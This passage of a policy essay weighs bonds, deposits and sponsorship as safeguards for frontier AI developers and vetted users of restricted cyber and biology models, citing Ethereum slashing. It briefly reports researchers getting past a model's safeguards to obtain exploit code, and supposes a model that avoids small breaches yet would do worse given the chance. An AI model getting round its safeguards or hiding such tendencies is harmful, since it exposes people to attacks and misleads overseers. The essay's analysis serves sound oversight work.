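That could still be enough to encourage cheap precautions. Suppose better barriers around a test cost $8 million and reduce the chance of an entry by 20 percentage points. If the authority collects after 80 percent of entries, skipping the barriers costs the company an expected $16 million (0.8 × 0.2 × $100 million), so it builds them.

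Now suppose the precaution is to delay a new model, which would reduce the risk by the same amount but cost $300 million in lost profit. The forfeiture would have to exceed $1.875 billion, nearly twice the whole bond, to make the delay worthwhile, so the company would release the model on schedule.

The authority could instead set the bond at 5 percent of revenue. With its reported revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI would post $3.5 billion, while a developer that had just passed the $500 million threshold would post $25 million. The charges would have to rise in proportion, so an unauthorised entry would cost OpenAI $350 million, which would still not justify the $300 million delay in the example.

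Tying up $3.5 billion at the 6-point gap used earlier would cost $210 million a year. OpenAI could probably afford this. But a company that spends heavily on computing power may have little spare cash despite high revenue, so it might prefer a letter of credit.

Losing $100 million would hardly threaten a company with tens of billions in revenue, whereas states hesitated to demand money from failing coal companies because the mines might close. The authority might still hesitate for other reasons, such as the government's own use of the company's models. The company could also afford a long appeal, so the draft moves the money into escrow first.

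When precautions are expensive, the order to stop would probably matter more than the bond. A company that ignored the order would lose the full $1 billion bond, and the authority could also withdraw the company's permission to operate, which could cost it $1 billion in revenue every five days.

### Harm that money cannot answer for

No payment can make up for deaths or other irreversible harm from a catastrophe. Ben Gil Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system could help someone release a worse virus. A $1 billion bond would cover less than 0.01% of that $16 trillion. Critics can also reasonably object that accepting a bond might make a reckless project look respectable.

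Defenders of the draft can reply that it charges the developer earlier, for a late report or a break-in, and isn't meant to pay for the catastrophe. The authority also learns of problems from the reports while there may be time to stop them.

How much the bond helps depends on whether provable warnings come before disasters. Suppose 70 out of 100 potential catastrophes would follow an earlier breach that the bond covers, and developers would report half of those breaches in time without the bond and 90 percent with it. If the authority prevents half of the catastrophes it hears about in time, it would prevent 17 or 18 of the 100 without the bond and 31 or 32 with it. The bond would therefore prevent 14 more catastrophes, a large benefit for a modest cost, but 68 or 69 would still happen.

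The real numbers are unknown, and the 70 could be far too high. Weil acknowledges that his punitive damages proposal has the same weakness, since it works poorly if catastrophes come without smaller harms first. He also warns that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. A developer could train its agents to stay out of other companies' computers, forfeit nothing for years, and still have a model that would do something much worse given the chance.

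To prevent a catastrophe that no earlier breach had signalled, the authority would have to act on tests and inspections before the developer trained or released the model. It would need the power to refuse permission. A3356 would give New York's secretary of state that power, but the RAISE Act's registration section does not provide it.

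## Customers of restricted AI models: would a deposit add anything?

AI developers already decide which customers may use their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that can help people break into computer systems or do advanced biology, but the generally available versions block much of that work. A hospital that wants to test its own network by attacking it has to apply for a version with fewer restrictions. The developer then acts as the licensing authority and the hospital as the licensee.

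### How the companies admit users

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access lets organisations develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and break into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

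An individual shows a passport or similar ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to certain security controls. For Red Team Access, the controls include background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also have public information about its services and provide recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference.

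By default, Anthropic keeps data from approved users so that it can look for misuse. It caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak, which it expanded with two access tiers in August 2026 (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks and specialised cyber models. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red. Organisations pass a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, an identity-verification company, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a device that proves who is logging in. Both tiers also involve continuous monitoring, according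 to the trade-press article *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

OpenAI admits organisations to its biology programme if their research fits their institutional mission. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers must notify the company within 24 hours of suspecting misuse. Anthropic developed a biology programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time of *Made with Fable 5.1*.

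Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms for these programmes include a deposit, bond or surety. Customers pay for what they use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But OpenAI says a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

The closest thing to a bond is an indemnity in OpenAI's cyber terms. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. If a use that breaks the terms leaves OpenAI owing money to a third party, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. Like a coal company's self-bond, the indemnity depends on the customer's ability to pay. A two-person testing firm could sign it, cause a billion dollars of damage and be unable to cover the bill. The indemnity also has no penal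 sum, so it requires no payment from a customer whose breach harms no outsider.

OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, so a customer that had paid $50,000 in advance could lose the unused balance. This works a little like forfeiting a deposit.

### The government steps in

In June 2026 the US government intervened in who could use two developers' models. One was Anthropic, which had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

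The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026), and four days later the government lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

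Two White House offices meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. The limits had ended by 8 July, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The advocacy group ARI still calls the two episodes a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

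Customer deposits would not have settled either dispute, because the government wanted to know whether people could get past the safeguards and who was using the models. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans.

The episode also shows why a licence needs clear conditions. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models under a fair legal process, but complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A customer would be unwise to post a large deposit that it could lose on such vague grounds.

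### A hospital, a thief and a spy

Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI required a $100,000 deposit from each organisation that wanted advanced cyber capabilities, and kept the money if anyone misused the account.

A hospital security team does not want to attack anyone, so a deposit would deter little misconduct. It would cost the hospital $6,000 a year at the 6-point gap used earlier. A large hospital could afford that, but a small rural one might drop its application and be left with weaker defences.

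The deposit could still encourage the hospital to guard its credentials. Suppose better key management costs $10,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft and misuse by 5 percentage points. If the company collects the deposit after 80 percent of such incidents, the deposit would have to exceed $250,000 to make the precaution worthwhile for the hospital. Tying up that much would cost the hospital $15,000 a year, more than the precaution itself. Making the precaution a condition of access is cheaper, and Anthropic does this by requiring customers to replace access keys at least every seven days.

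Suppose a criminal group steals the hospital's credentials. Investigators would trace the activity to the hospital's account through the company's logs, but they might be unable to identify the thief. The deposit belongs to the hospital, so it doesn't screen out or deter the thief. It would only add a $100,000 loss to the hospital's other problems. Replacing keys every week helps more, because a stolen key soon stops working.

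If the group opened its own account under a false identity, it would have to risk its own money. That could exclude petty criminals, but a gang expecting a $2 million ransom would probably pay. A deposit works better against schemes that need many accounts. Anthropic says people often use thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. With a $100 deposit per account, someone with 5,000 accounts would lose $500,000 if the company caught every one, while an honest user would lose about $6 a year in interest. But these operations mostly target models on general sale, and the restricted programmes already check identities.

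A state agency could apply through a front company. The agency could easily find $100,000, or even $10 million, and might consider losing it a normal operating expense. The deposit would neither screen out nor deter the agency, and could make the front company look more respectable. Investigators might identify the company from the logs, but proving who controlled it would probably take bank records or intelligence. The deposit could help slightly with that proof, because the payment leaves a trail.

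Requiring a small testing firm to be at least a year old may hinder the agency more than the money would, because any firm it set up would have to wait a year to qualify. But the agency could buy an older firm or recruit an employee at a genuine one. To detect this, the company would have to investigate the firm's owners and clients and monitor what its staff did with the model.

### Ethereum's automatic penalties

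A deposit can work well when a breach is easy to prove, as it is on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. Participants called validators propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. Each validator deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and signs its messages with a secret key.

A validator breaks the rules if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot or two different votes for the same round. Each vote links an earlier point in the record to a later one, and a validator also breaks the rules if one of its votes spans the whole stretch covered by another. Any of these breaches could help someone create two conflicting versions of the record.

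Anyone who finds the two signed messages can submit them as proof. The software checks the signatures, takes part of the deposit and starts removing the validator from the network. Nobody has to show that the validator intended or caused harm.

The penalty, known as slashing, has two main parts. Since an upgrade in May 2025, the first part has been tiny, at less than 0.01 ether for a validator with 32. About 18 days later, the software takes a second part according to this formula:

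penalty = B × min(1, 3 × S / T)

The penalty for an Ethereum validator caught breaking the rules depends on the share of all deposited ether held by validators caught over a period of about 36 days. If that share is 1 percent, a validator with 32 ether on deposit loses 0.96 ether. At 10 percent it loses 9.6 ether, and at a third or more it loses the whole deposit. The penalty rises with the share because a single offender has probably made a mistake, while thousands offending together may be attacking the network.

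Slashing is rare. By September 2025, roughly 500 validators had been slashed in almost five years, and more than a million were active. That month, 39 were slashed in one incident, apparently because of operators' errors. Most known cases have a similar cause, such as running the same key on two computers.

The deposits may have deterred attacks, but standard validator software is also designed to avoid signing contradictory messages, so the low count doesn't show how much the deposits contributed. Validators also aren't slashed for misconduct that leaves no contradictory signatures, such as leaving someone's transactions out of their blocks.

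### Why misuse of a model is harder to prove

Whether a request to an AI model is misuse usually depends on facts outside the conversation. Suppose two customers ask for code to exploit the same flaw in a hospital's login system. One has a contract to test the system and the other plans to hold patients' records to ransom. Their requests could be identical, and a digital signature would prove only which account sent each one.

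Even after an attack, its link to the model may be unclear. The attacker could have edited the code, used several models or split the job among accounts. Some customers are also exempt from Anthropic's data retention, so the company may have no conversation to examine.

Automatic forfeiture would have to rely on software's uncertain estimates of a user's intentions. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. That is sensible when a wrongly flagged user only has a request refused, but much less so if the user would lose $100,000. Suppose 10 of 10,000 approved customers are misusing a model, and a filter catches 9 of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest customers. The company would take deposits from 9 wrongdoers and about 100 honest customers.

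Some breaches are easier for a company to prove, such as a customer lying about its business registration or using its access to serve outside clients without approval. The customer could lose its deposit for these breaches, with an independent panel to hear appeals. The company could also copy Ethereum's rising penalty, taking $1,000 for a single account that broke the rules but far more per account if one group controlled 500 of them. It would first have to show that the accounts were connected.

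### Deposits posted for AI agents

Some developers want to bring deposits of this kind to AI agents, which can hire each other and handle payments. In August 2025, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, a standard that provides public registries for an agent's identity, its reputation and checks on its work. In one possible check, other participants repeat the agent's work with their own deposits at risk. The standard leaves the penalties to whoever runs the check.

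In EigenAI, a system described in early 2026, an operator runs a language model on fixed hardware and software so that the same request always produces exactly the same answer. The operator signs the answer, and a challenger can have the request run again. If the two answers differ, the operator can lose its deposit.

Running a request a second time and comparing the results could catch an operator that secretly used a cheaper model or altered an answer. But an operator that faithfully ran a request for ransomware would pass the check, because the second run would produce the same ransomware.

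A company that could lose a $10,000 deposit may supervise its AI agent more closely, but the agent itself may not act any differently unless its training or instructions make it avoid the loss. There seems to be no published field test of whether such deposits reduce harm by AI agents. Ethereum's experience with deposits is useful evidence about provable errors by validators, but it doesn't show whether deposits would work for AI agents.

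### Letting an institution vouch for a user

Another option is sponsorship, in which a university, hospital or software foundation vouches for a user and accepts a penalty if the user misuses the model. The sponsor already knows things that an AI company would struggle to find out, such as what the user is working on and whether colleagues trust him. The penalty also gives the sponsor, like a bail bondsman, a reason to monitor the user after he is approved.

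A sponsor might not need to deposit anything. Suppose a university sponsors 200 researchers, and access is worth $10,000 a year to each. If one researcher's misuse could make all 200 lose access for a year, the university has $2 million at stake without tying up any capital.

That penalty would punish 199 innocent people, though, and an AI company might hesitate to impose it on a large customer. A deposit could help here, because a $100,000 forfeiture would let the company punish careless supervision without stopping everyone's work. As in the draft bond for developers, the company could reduce the forfeiture if the customer reported promptly.

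Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic can approve a security firm to use Claude on clients' behalf, provided the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners use cyber models in their work for clients, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its access. In Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a verified laboratory head can add their researchers to a discounted plan, but this doesn't give them access to the restricted biology capabilities.

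Sponsorship would be hardest on independent researchers, many of whom find and report flaws in widely used software. Anthropic already limits them to its lowest tier, and they can't apply for Daybreak Red. Those who get access can lose it by accident. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people describe failing a new identity check after a technical fault removed their access.

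If a sponsor were compulsory, a talented researcher with no institutional ties would have to persuade an institution to take a risk on him for little in return. The institution might charge him, insist on approving what he publishes, or refuse because he had criticised its software. A $100,000 deposit would be no easier for someone who earns $60,000 a year from finding flaws. A surety bond would cost him $3,000 to $5,000 a year even at the 3 to 5 percent quoted for oil operators, if any surety would sell him one.

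Sponsorship would do less damage as an extra route into the higher tiers. A software foundation could vouch for a few independent researchers whose earlier reports it had checked, and the AI company could limit them to testing named programs until they had a longer record. Researchers without a sponsor would keep the access they have now. The foundation would need money or staff to supervise the researchers it sponsored, and the AI companies could pay for that, since they want more people to find flaws before criminals do.
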